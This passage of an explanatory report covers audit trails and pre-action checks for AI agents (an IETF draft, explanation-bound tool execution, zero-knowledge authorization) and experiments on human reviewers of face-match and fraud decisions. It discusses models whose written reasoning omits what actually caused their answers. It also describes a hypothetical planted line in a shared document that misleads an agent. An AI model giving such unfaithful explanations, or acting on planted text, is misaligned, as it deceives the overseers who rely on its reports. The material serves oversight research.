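The September revision also lets each agent run its own store and send its records to the agents it deals with. The May version, Kuehlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), did not include this option. It saves a separate connection, but Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it places more trust in the agent's operator.

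The draft is also unclear about who writes an action record. One passage assigns this to the agent, while others assign it to the service where the action took effect. The difference matters to Dana's reviewer because the payroll service's record shows the request as it arrived, whereas the agent's record is another statement from the party under investigation.

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that the architecture does not solve: a hostile service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among all the operators, and the alignment of the model behind the agent. The records can include the agent's reasoning if the model exposes it. A signature and a receipt would then prove that the agent produced a certain explanation at 14:13, but they would not be evidence that the explanation is true.

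The draft has little formal standing so far because it is an individual submission that no working group has adopted. It expires in March 2027. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a session on forming a working group. The request's public history shows that it was declined on 6 July 2026, without a stated reason. Thomas Fossati had commented in May, in the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, that the plan seemed to overlap considerably with existing groups, but the history does not connect this comment to the decision.

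The session took place in November at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, and Flanagan lists it among the meeting's identity-related events. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the proposed group's scope. It excluded presentations of draft solutions, so the session was about whether to take up the problem, not whether to approve this design.

### When several agents keep separate logs

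In the payroll example, each log can be accurate even though none of them shows the mistake. The directory's log records that two people matched, the subagent's log records which one it returned, and the payroll service's log records which record it sent. The log from Dana's agent may record only that it received a number.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes the same problem in the screens on which people approve agents' work. A label such as "Schedule follow-up emails" can hide five tools, one of which queries a database of 50,000 customer records. When the work passes between agents, each agent's screen shows a different part of it and none shows the whole. A generative AI model produced these scenarios and an expert reviewed them, so they show how the problem could arise but not how often it does.

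With a shared trace identifier, an auditor could collect the records of Dana's task:

| Event | Recorded by | Parent event | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| int-001 | Dana's app | None | Request for Ana Silva's November hours |
| del-002 | Dana's agent | int-001 | Subagent may search the directory |
| act-003 | Directory | del-002 | Search for "A. Silva", with a hash of the result |
| act-004 | Payroll service | int-001 | Record 4417 read |

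This trail is much better than four separate logs because the auditor can see that a search for an ambiguous name came before the request to payroll. But the trail doesn't show that the number 4417 came from that search. Each sample record in the draft refers to one parent, and an action's parent is the user interaction that motivated it. The payroll request depended on both Dana's instruction and the directory's answer, but a single reference can't record both. The auditor has to infer the connection or find it in the messages between the agents.

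The auditor can use the hash to confirm that a search result is unaltered, but only if somebody kept the result. If the directory deleted it after a week, the auditor can't recover the two names from the hash.

Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend hashes for privacy, which is a reasonable concern because a trail that lets an auditor follow Dana's task also lets others learn about her. The trace identifier links her activity across services, and the chain of parents reveals the rough size and shape of the task. Flanagan gives the example of a person who wants a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in the transaction needs to know all of that, but a complete trail could combine it.

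The draft suggests protections such as encrypting the chain's identifiers so that only a particular auditor can read them, or replacing the chain with an opaque code when a task leaves the company. These measures make Dana harder to track, but an auditor then needs the cooperation of whoever holds the keys. If the subagent belongs to another firm, the payroll company's auditor may be unable to trace the chain outside the company.

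### Checking an agent's claims before it acts

An audit trail helps after Artur's hours have gone to the wrong person. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose a check that runs before the request. The agent must submit a structured explanation, and a server compares its claims with facts the agent does not control.

The agent explains its request in a form with fixed fields. It states the purpose of the request, the tool, the policy it relies on, the expected effect, the level of risk and its own uncertainty. It also lists any untrusted material it has read and gives hashes of the evidence. The server holds the current policy, the tool's official description, the request itself and its own record of what the user asked for, which Zhu and Wang call an intent certificate.

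The comparison has three possible outcomes:

- *Allow*, if every claim matches and the tool is not high-risk.
- *Review*, if something is uncertain, missing or risky. A person then has to look at the request before anything happens.
- *Deny*, if a claim contradicts an important fact, such as the target of the request.

For quantities, the server requires:

amount in the request ≤ amount the agent claims ≤ amount the user's intent allows

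Suppose Dana's instruction covers 15 records and an agent requests 12. The agent passes if it claims "up to 15" but fails if it claims "up to 20", because that claim exceeds her instruction even though the request itself is within the limit.

Even a good explanation can't give an agent extra permission. The system combines three decisions (the ordinary authorization check, the check of the explanation and any separate control on the action's effects) and applies the strictest. If the token doesn't cover bank details, the agent can't get them by explaining why Dana needs them. Similarly, if the agent declares high uncertainty, the request goes to review, but declaring low uncertainty doesn't make the decision more lenient. The server doesn't use free text when it decides.

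The result in Dana's case depends on what the server knows about her request:

| Employee in the agent's claim | Employee in the request | Server's record of Dana's intent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | 4417 | Employee 4471 | Deny, because the claim and the request disagree |
| 4417 | 4417 | Employee 4471 | Deny, because the request goes beyond the intent |
| 4417 | 4417 | One employee's overtime | Allow, or review if the tool is high-risk |

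In the last row, the agent has described its mistaken request accurately, and the server's record is too vague to reveal the mistake. A person or program must convert "Ana Silva" to 4471 before the check can work. If the same faulty search supplies the number for the intent certificate, then the certificate, the claim and the request will all contain 4417 and so match. Zhu and Wang state that their guarantees assume the server's facts are correct.

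They tested the design on 136 scenarios they wrote themselves, covering tasks such as exporting records and creating expenses. In 96 of these, the explanation or request contradicted a fact, and in 32, something was doubtful or incomplete. The other eight had no such problems. The table compares the full check with three weaker ones, using counts calculated from the published rates.

| Check | Contradictory cases allowed (of 96) | Doubtful cases allowed (of 32) |
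|---|---|---|
| Accept any written reason | 60 | 20 |
| Require a correctly completed form | 55 | 5 |
| Compare the claims with the request | 35 | 5 |
| Compare the claims with all the server's facts | 0 | 0 |

Zhu and Wang defined the right answers by the same rules that the software follows, so the zeros show only that the software implements those rules. The results for the weaker checks are more informative. Comparing the explanation only with the request still allowed 35 contradictory cases, because an explanation can agree with a request that is itself wrong.

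In another test, they connected the check to a system that could prepare actions but not carry them out. The check let through none of the 48 contradictory requests and all 20 that were in order or merely doubtful. They also adapted 12 attacks on a banking agent from AgentDojo, a public set of security tests. Existing controls had already stopped all 12 and sent them to review, so the new check prevented no additional harm and only changed the result from review to denial. That could still be useful, since reviewers who get fewer obvious attacks have more time for difficult cases.

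The study had no human participants, and Zhu and Wang put operators' comprehension outside its scope. This is a serious gap for a system that relies on people to handle doubtful requests. When a case reaches review, the stored record contains the results of 18 comparisons. If one failed, a reviewer might spot it. In the last row of Dana's table, a reviewer might see 18 matches next to the number 4417 and approve the request. Zhu and Wang warn that a verified record may raise an operator's confidence even when the facts are wrong, and they recommend measuring unsafe approvals, not just trust.

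### Proving that a request satisfied a policy

The server in Zhu and Wang's design can read the request and the facts behind it, which an agent's owner would sometimes prefer to keep private. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, September 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without disclosing the private data that make it true.

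In their model, the agent gives the service a public statement *x* and a proof, and keeps a set of private data *w*. The public statement contains the agent's identifier, a hash of the request, a hash of the circumstances, the policy version, a one-time number and a time. The private data include the agent's secret key, the full request and any attributes that the policy depends on, such as Dana's position. The relation *R*(*x*, *w*) equals 1 only if four conditions hold:

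1. The secret key belongs to the agent's public identifier.
2. The private request produces the public hash of the request.
3. The private circumstances produce the public hash of the circumstances.
4. The policy accepts the attributes, the request and the circumstances.

Each condition blocks a particular abuse. Without the second, for example, an agent could obtain a proof for a harmless request and attach it to a different one. The service also checks that the one-time number is unused and the time is recent, so a thief can't resubmit an old proof.

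Suppose the policy lets managers read overtime hours for anyone at their site. Dana's agent could then produce a valid proof for record 4417, because the policy allows her to read Artur's hours. If the policy covered only a manager's own team, the agent could not produce a valid proof for Artur, who works in accounts, but it could still produce one for the wrong member of Dana's team. A valid proof shows that the policy allowed the request. It reflects what Dana wanted only if someone has written her wishes into the policy.

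The method's privacy also hides the mistake, because a reviewer who has only the public statement sees a hash instead of the employee number. With the original request, the reviewer could recompute the hash and confirm that the proof covered that request. But the hash may protect Artur less than it seems to, because the model defines it without a random value. Someone who knew everything except the four-digit employee number could try all 10,000 possibilities.

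Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype of part of the model. Over 20 runs, producing a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking it took 309, including the time to start the program. At that speed, the delay would hardly be noticeable with one proof for a whole task, but it might be noticeable with a proof for each of several hundred tool calls. The prototype has one fixed policy and leaves out the hash of the circumstances. It doesn't handle chains of agents, and no independent cryptographer has audited it.

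A proof doesn't reveal the agent's reasoning or show that the system later carried out the request the proof covered, since an agent could obtain approval for one request and then run another. Detecting that would require evidence from the moment of execution, such as the payroll service's own action record. Circumstances can also change between the check and the action. For example, Dana might lose her manager's role.

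The proof can show outsiders that the policy was satisfied without giving them access to the company's files. The audit record shows what the payroll service received, but neither it nor the proof explains why the agent asked for 4417.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An agent's written reason for a request can fail in two ways. It can misdescribe the request, for example by naming Ana when the request is for Artur's record. A server or a careful reviewer can catch this error by comparing the reason with the facts. The reason can also describe the request correctly but leave out what led the agent to make it. Such a reason is unfaithful, and comparing it with the request does not reveal the omission.

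Early experiments on language models showed that the omission is common. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and wrote explanations that justified the answer without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, biases of this sort lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

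Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the same idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added a hint to each question and selected the cases in which it changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The method is convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. But both experiments used exam-style questions and models that have since been replaced, so the percentages can't be applied to a current agent that requests payroll records. The experiments do show that fluent reasoning is weak evidence of what caused an answer.

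In July 2026, Zhu and Wang tested the easier question of whether models can describe a proposed action correctly on the form. Four models each attempted 12 invented tasks twice, with all the necessary facts in the prompt. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B each produced forms that led to the expected decision in all 24 attempts. Nemotron 3 Nano 30B succeeded in 7, and most of its failures were due to malformed output. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 16, and the other 8 attempts failed because the hosting service did not respond.

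The models then received feedback and tried again, but this did not help overall. Eight attempts that had led to the expected decision no longer did, and only three improved. In 64 attempts, the server never permitted an action that it should have denied. These results are encouraging about the form, at least for the two stronger models, but they only measure the accuracy of the description. A model could score 24 out of 24 while leaving out everything that influenced its choice of action.

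The form does deal with one kind of omission. If the agent has read untrusted material, such as an email from outside the company, the server records this itself and denies any request that doesn't list the material. A reviewer can therefore learn that the agent read the email. The agent also states whether the email influenced it, but the server treats that answer as advisory because it cannot check it.

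This matters because an attack can leave the same traces as an accident. Suppose there had been no ambiguous search, and a document in a shared folder had contained a planted line giving Ana's number as 4417. The agent might have written exactly the same reason, and the payroll record would have been identical. In the first case the company should fix its directory search, and in the second it should look for an intruder. A reviewer who accepts "I looked up her employee number" as the full story may never ask where the agent looked. (Written descriptions of faces carry a similar risk.)

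An auditor can test a suspected cause by running the task again without it, much as the experimenters compared answers with and without a hint. The test needs repeated runs because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. If the agent requested 4417 in 9 of 20 runs when the directory returned both names, and in none of 20 when it returned only Ana's, that would be good evidence that the ambiguous search caused the error, whatever reason the agent gave. To run the test, the auditor needs the same version of the model and the original instructions, documents and search results. A company that kept only hashes to protect Dana's and Artur's privacy could confirm which request went out but couldn't repeat the conditions that led to it.

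## Experiments on people checking face-match decisions

Only experiments with people can show how often reviewers catch wrong decisions. The closest direct evidence comes from studies in which psychologists show volunteers two photographs of faces, tell them what a face-matching system decided, and let them overrule it. This closely resembles a reviewer's job in authentication, and because the researchers know the true answer for every pair, they can count how many wrong decisions and how many right ones people overturn.

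In most of these experiments, people see only a label, such as "same" or "different". Two studies also tested showing the similarity score behind the decision, which is the most basic kind of explanation.

### A score compared with a bare label

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) compared the two displays under fairly realistic conditions. They assembled 160 pairs of photographs of men, chosen to reflect London's ethnic mix, only 16 of which (10%) were mismatches. The decisions came from a real face-matching system, with no errors added. One group of 54 Londoners saw the system's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

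Every participant judged each pair twice, first alone and then with the system's output displayed above the photographs. They answered on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". The researchers had told them that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. The researchers had also rescaled the system's scores to put the threshold at 0.5, which they thought people would find easier to understand.

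The system's output made both groups better at telling matches from mismatches by almost the same amount. However, the group with labels was more inclined to answer "match", which makes it easier to miss an impostor.

People who saw the score changed their confidence ratings a lot when the score was far from the threshold and only a little when it was close. The correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68 for genuine pairs and 0.63 for mismatches. People who saw only the label showed no such relationship, so a borderline decision raised their confidence as much as a clear one. Mueller and colleagues describe this as overconfidence and recommend showing reviewers the score.

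They have in mind cases like Dana's sister, who unlocked the phone with a score of 0.63 against a threshold of 0.60. A reviewer who saw the score would know that the match was borderline, but one who saw only the word "match" could not distinguish it from a high-scoring match by Dana herself.

The difference in bias is harder to interpret because the two groups took part in consecutive studies and were not randomly assigned. A third group of 111 people, who were not told about any system, leaned towards "match" about as much as the label group did in its unaided ratings. The scores may therefore have reduced a tendency that people develop anyway when most pairs match.

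A more serious limit is that the experiment can't show whether a score helps people catch errors, because the system was right on all 160 pairs. For the same reason, the overconfidence on borderline pairs did no harm here.

The experiment does show people making the opposite mistake, which is overruling correct decisions. Nobody reached 100% accuracy, so every participant did this at least once, even though they had been told the system was almost never wrong. One reason may be that people's judgments of resemblance differ from the system's scores. For genuine pairs, the correlation between those scores and people's similarity ratings was only 0.54.

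Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, had already tested both displays with a system that made errors. Their algorithm classified all 168 pairs in a standard test correctly, so they reversed its decision on the pairs closest to its threshold, where a real system is most likely to be wrong. Participants judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with the system's help. The researchers told them that the system would be right 97.6% of the time, which meant two errors in the 84 pairs.

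People's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5% when they saw a label, and from 76.2% to 86.6% in a separate experiment that showed a label and a score. Accuracy barely changed in control groups without help. According to Mueller and colleagues, the score gave no benefit beyond that of the label. They suggest that a benefit might have gone unnoticed because participants could answer only "same" or "different", with no way to express doubt.

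The reasons to show scores are therefore better-calibrated confidence and less bias towards "match". Neither experiment showed that a score helps people catch more wrong decisions. In both of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people would have done much better by accepting every decision.

### How many wrong decisions people overturn

Four other studies also included wrong decisions. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), groups of 30 students judged 210 face pairs, of which 15 were mismatches. The researchers assigned the labels themselves instead of using a real algorithm, and made 60% of them right, 20% wrong and 20% "unresolved".

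In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels. The labels influenced them anyway. Students correctly judged 81% of genuine pairs with a right label but 72% with a wrong one, and 69% and 61% of mismatches. In the second experiment, the researchers told a new group that some labels were wrong and asked them to check each pair carefully. This was the result:

| Label | Genuine pairs judged correctly | Mismatches judged correctly |
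|---|---|---|
| Right | 85% | 70% |
| "Unresolved" | 74% | 69% |
| Wrong | 66% | 48% |

Students recognised 69% of mismatches when the system gave no decision. Correct labels hardly improved this, but when the system wrongly labelled the two people as the same, students recognised only 48%. A reviewer might therefore catch more impostors by judging the photographs before seeing the system's decision.

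A third experiment tested how wrong labels affect people who have come to trust a system. The students saw no wrong labels in the first two-thirds of the task, and in the first third they also received feedback on their answers. When wrong labels appeared in the last third, accuracy on mismatches was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one, compared with 22 points in the second experiment.

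Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers a paper survey with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw no labels, while others saw pairs labelled "same" or "different", supposedly by a computer or by a person. Half of these labels were wrong. Volunteers judged 25% of mismatched pairs to be the same person when the label was "same", and 17% when it was "different". The supposed source made no difference, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

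The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before answering "same", but did not measurably reduce their ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Benk and Miller found the same shift in criterion with themes and words.

The remaining two studies used simulated systems based on a real algorithm. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) tested 160 people with a system that was right on 38 of 40 pairs. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 people with a system that was right on 72 of 78 pairs.

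The next table applies the condition under which review reduces errors. As before, *h* is the share of wrong decisions that people overturn, and *f* is the share of right decisions they overturn. The values are calculated from the published results, and those for the time-pressure study are estimates. The row for Fysh and Bindemann covers their second experiment and leaves out the "unresolved" labels.

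| Study | Decisions that were wrong | *h* | *f* | *h*/*f* | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | 50% | 71% | 23% | 3.1 | 1 |
| Fysh and Bindemann | 25% | 65% | 16% | 4.0 | 3 |
| Hua and colleagues | 7.7% | 26% | 17% | 1.6 | 12 |
| Carragher and colleagues | 5% | 56% | 7% | 8 | 19 |
| Carragher and Hancock, label | 2.4% | – | 14–17% | At most 6 | 41 |
| Carragher and Hancock, label and score | 2.4% | – | 11–14% | At most 7 | 41 |

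For pairs with wrong labels, Carragher and Hancock's table gives the change in accuracy instead of the level. In the label experiment, accuracy fell by 15 points on mismatches and 5 points on genuine pairs. The last two rows therefore show the range *f* could take, whatever the value of *h*.

People reduced the number of errors only in the first two rows, where the systems were far worse than any that a company would use. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, most of the benefit came from correcting false rejections of genuine users, because 13 of every 14 wrong labels called a genuine pair "different". Only one in 40 of the pairs labelled "same" was wrong. For checking to reduce errors among those pairs, the ratio had to exceed 39, but it was about 3.

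With the more accurate systems, human review increased the number of errors. In Carragher and Hancock's label experiment, errors would have increased even if people had corrected both of the system's mistakes, because they would also have overturned about 14 correct decisions. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues compared these data with statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions. People's performance was consistent with some of the least efficient models.

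In their last experiment, Carragher and Hancock had the system err on some face pairs that more than 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Participants still often failed to correct these errors.

These comparisons treat every error as equally harmful. In the 2024 study, review would have been worthwhile if a missed error did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless correction, which is plausible when the missed error lets an impostor through. In the time-pressure study, the threshold was about 7.5 times.

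### Trust and time pressure

Before the aided part of the 2024 study, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the system to help them. The 130 who said yes improved by a median of 10 percentage points with its help, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who said no. But those who said yes corrected an average of 1.06 of the system's two errors, compared with 1.33 for those who said no. Both groups judged about 1.55 of the same two pairs correctly on average when they saw them without the system's decision.

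People who trusted the system therefore accepted more of its decisions, right and wrong, much as people do when an explanation is persuasive. The comparison of errors is tentative because the researchers had not planned it and few people distrusted the system. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to trust or distrust the system, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Of the 160 participants, 37 were more accurate than the system, including 15 who got every pair right. Those who at least equalled the system had averaged 85.7% without help, compared with 79.2% for the rest. There were only two errors to catch, so luck probably accounts for some of the best scores. Still, the result suggests that choosing skilled reviewers could matter as much as choosing what to show them.

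Hua and colleagues showed participants each pair of photographs for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the system's label and then gave a final answer. On average, the label raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's 92.3%. The gain was larger with two seconds than with ten, because people's first answers were worse and they changed them more often.

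People switched to the system's answer far more often when they were less confident in their own. On face pairs the system got right, they switched in 30% of cases where they had been guessing, but in 6.7% where they had been "definitely" sure. On pairs it got wrong, the figures were nearly the same, at 33% and 6.7%.

These percentages include cases in which the person already agreed with the system. When the two disagreed, people accepted the system's answer roughly half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. These shares are estimates from the published totals. The difference is small, so people had little sense of when to accept the system's answer over their own.

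Hua and colleagues did not find that people accepted significantly more errors when viewing times were shorter. However, each viewing time included only two wrong decisions per person, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect. Accuracy on the pairs with wrong decisions fell, compared with the first answers, by 44% with two seconds of viewing, 45% with five and 31% with ten.

The conditions were also unusually hard. The photographs had disappeared by the time the label appeared, so participants could not look at the faces again after a disagreement, as a reviewer at a company normally could. The low value of *h* in this study may therefore reflect reviewing from memory more than reviewing quickly.

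### Rare impostors and experienced staff

In most of these experiments, mismatches were far more common than impostors are in ordinary use. Half of the pairs were mismatches in the studies by Howard, Carragher, Hua and their colleagues. People miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare, and professional groups have shown the same effect. The values of *h* for false acceptances may therefore be higher than they would be in everyday work.

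The bias can also develop quickly. In Mueller and colleagues' label group, the inclination to answer "match" grew sharply within the first 40 pairs and then levelled off. It grew more gradually in the group that saw scores. A company might have to counter the bias from the start of a shift, for instance by including known impostor cases among the real ones.

The volunteers in these studies were students or members of the public, and trained staff might do better. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this with Australian passport officers in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Commercial software searched a large passport database for faces resembling an applicant's photograph, and the officer decided whether any of eight candidates was the same person, which is a different task from one-to-one verification.

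| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and other untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review applications | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewing officers used this kind of software daily and had an average of 8.2 years in the job, yet they did no better than untrained people. The examiners did clearly better than the officers. Across both professional groups, accuracy ranged from 20% to 85% and was unrelated to length of service. White and colleagues could not tell whether the examiners' advantage came from training, feedback, natural ability or some combination, and the sample was small, with only seven examiners.

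The error rates don't apply to a face match on a phone. Someone comparing two photographs can be right half the time by guessing, but the officers in this experiment had nine possible answers. The photographs of adults were also taken almost ten years apart on average, and each officer had at most 18 seconds per list.

Two findings are more likely to apply. Routine experience alone did not make reviewers accurate, so a company should test its staff instead of relying on their years of service. The software also made the officers' task harder by picking out the most similar faces from more than a million. A verification threshold similarly leaves reviewers with the most convincing impostors.

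### False acceptances and false rejections

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) argue in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the two kinds of error need separate tests, because a good system's false acceptances are probably harder for a reviewer to notice than its false rejections.

The experiments give mixed evidence on which wrong labels people correct more often. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, students corrected 66% of wrong "different" labels and 48% of wrong "same" labels. Howard and colleagues' volunteers corrected 66% of wrong "different" labels and 75% of wrong "same" labels. But neither study used a real algorithm's errors. The researchers put wrong "same" labels on mismatched pairs in general, while a real system would make that mistake mainly with close lookalikes. Both studies may therefore overstate how easy false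 acceptances are to catch.

Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases*, used face pairs that were difficult for real models. In their first survey, 60 people judged 40 pairs on which the models' certainty ranged from very low to very high. They were right on 83% of impostor pairs but only 51% of genuine ones, so people working alone aren't necessarily worse at spotting impostors than at recognizing genuine pairs. The survey hid the models' decisions to avoid influencing the answers, so it can't show how many of those impostors people would have caught after reading "match".

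In further surveys, people were more accurate than the models on pairs where the models' certainty was below 10%. Knoche and Rigoll then used a program that accepted a model's decision if the model's certainty was high enough, and otherwise considered the person's answer and confidence. Across three models and four collections of photographs, accuracy rose by 0 to 2.35 percentage points. The largest gain came with a model that performed poorly on masked faces, where the program used human answers for 31% of the pairs.

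The gains are modest, but the method avoids the two main problems in the other experiments. People answer without seeing a label that might sway them, and they can't overrule the many decisions about which the model is confident. The method also uses the similarity score to help determine whether the company needs a reviewer at all, rather than to explain a decision to the reviewer.

### Heatmaps for synthetic faces

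In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2023), Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues tested heatmaps with 1,560 participants, who judged whether a face was a real photograph or a computer-generated image. In the main experiment, each person judged 18 images alone, then another 18 with a model's decision, a heatmap of the regions that influenced the model, or both.

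People were right about 56% of the time without help. Seeing only the model's decision raised this to 59% with conventionally trained models and 61% with models trained using people's markings of important regions. The heatmap did not raise accuracy, either alone or together with the decision, even with the second kind of model, whose heatmaps were closer to the regions that people marked.

People generally agreed with the model more often when they saw its decision with the heatmap than when they saw the decision alone. Boyd and colleagues suggest that the extra information made people more confident in a model that was often wrong. If so, the heatmap worked as a persuasive explanation.

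However, the conventional models were right only about 50% of the time on these images, and the others about 60%. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap is little help to a reviewer if the model does no better than chance. The display was also confusing because it was an animation that showed the heatmaps of ten separate models one after another over ten seconds.

Boyd and colleagues then replaced the models with prepared labels that were right 90% of the time, without heatmaps. People who did not know how accurate the labels were judged 63% of cases correctly, compared with 65% for people who did know. The averages for the first group imply that people in it rejected about half of the wrong labels and more than a third of the right ones. The models were therefore not the only cause of low accuracy in the main experiment, because people also made poor use of much more accurate labels.

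The finding about agreement is relevant to face verification, where a heatmap could make a wrong match look well founded. The lack of improvement in accuracy is less certain to apply. A person judging one synthetic face has nothing to compare it with, so a bright patch on the cheek only shows where the model found evidence. In verification, the reviewer can compare the same cheek in two photographs, which is closer to Fok and Weld's idea of an explanation that people can check.

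### The missing test of heatmaps

None of these experiments gave reviewers heatmaps for wrong face matches, so even the most closely related evidence doesn't test whether such maps help people catch a face-matching system's errors. In April 2023, Knoche and Rigoll listed an experiment with explanation maps as future work.

Existing studies suggest how to design an experiment on whether a map helps people check face-match decisions. Carragher and Hancock's method would supply wrong decisions close to the threshold, although false matches from a real system would be better. One group could see the decision and score, and another could also see the map. Researchers would need to report *h* and *f* separately for acceptances and rejections, because a map could help with one and hurt with the other.

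The main practical difficulty would be that each participant sees few errors. Most of the studies with accurate systems gave each person only two wrong decisions to catch. Suppose people overturn half of the wrong acceptances without a map and 60% with one. If each participant saw a single wrong acceptance, a simple comparison would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing each person more errors would reduce that number, but the system would then seem less reliable than the ones reviewers supervise at work.

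## Experiments with fraud analysts and other case reviewers

Researchers have tested attributions by showing some reviewers a score alone and others the score with an explanation, an experiment that has yet to be run for face heatmaps. The reviewers included professional fraud analysts, who check card payments. Other experiments tested people who check suspicious emails, court files and AI-written summaries.

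### Why checking payments resembles checking logins

A fraud analyst at an online shop judges whether the person paying is entitled to use the card, much as a login reviewer judges whether the person signing in is who they claim to be. Both use a risk score from a trained model and named features such as the device, the browser and the location of the network address.

The shop in the two earliest experiments used scores from 0 to 1,000. Its system approved payments that scored below 500, which were 82.1% of the total, and rejected the 3.2% with the highest scores. Most payments in the middle range went to analysts, who spent roughly a minute on each. Only about 15% of the payments in this range were fraudulent.

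Fraud analysis also differs from login review. A card's owner usually disputes a fraudulent charge, so the shop learns about many of its mistakes, while a company may never hear about an impostor who read some files and left. The cost of an error is easier to estimate for a payment because the amount is known. A login reviewer may know the user or be able to look them up in company records, but a fraud analyst is usually dealing with a stranger. Analysts check payments within a certain range of scores, where the system makes no decision for them to overturn.

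### Two experiments with the same three analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional analysts to accept or decline real payments. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data with the score and an attribution listing six features. The attributions came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a tool for models built from decision trees. To make the comparison easier, the researchers selected payments so that half were fraudulent.

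In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts, giving each of them payments they had not seen before. They restored the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, and used 500 payments for each display instead of 200 or 300. They also added two sham explanations, one listing random features and the other listing useless ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

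| Information shown | 2021: accuracy | 2021: fraud caught | 2021: seconds per case | 2022: accuracy | 2022: fraud caught | 2022: seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
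| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but the recovery was not statistically significant. In the second, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and explanations did not improve accuracy further. Real explanations also did about as well as sham ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts significantly, by 14 to 16 seconds a case.

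Analysts with real explanations caught about 40% of the fraud, compared with 49% for analysts who saw only the score. The difference could be due to chance, because each display included only about 75 fraudulent payments, but a tool meant to expose impostors should increase the share of fraud caught.

Accuracy is a poor guide here. Approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any display, but would have caught no fraud at all. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the money lost:

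percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue possible with perfect decisions

The researchers counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value. They counted refusing a legitimate customer as a loss of 0.8 times the value, assuming a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing later business worth three times as much. Regret was 8.9% with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with real explanations, but the difference was again not significant.

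The analysts were worth having because of these costs. If approval is the default, *h* is the share of frauds they refused and *f* is the share of legitimate payments they refused. The ratio *h*/*f* ranged from 2.6 to 4.8 across the displays, below the 5.7 needed to reduce the number of errors. But a missed fraud cost 3.75 times as much as a wrongful refusal, so the ratio needed to reduce total cost is only about 1.5 if fraudulent and legitimate payments have similar values.

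The analysts said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. They rated the sham explanations much lower, so they could tell good information from bad, but their decisions hardly differed.

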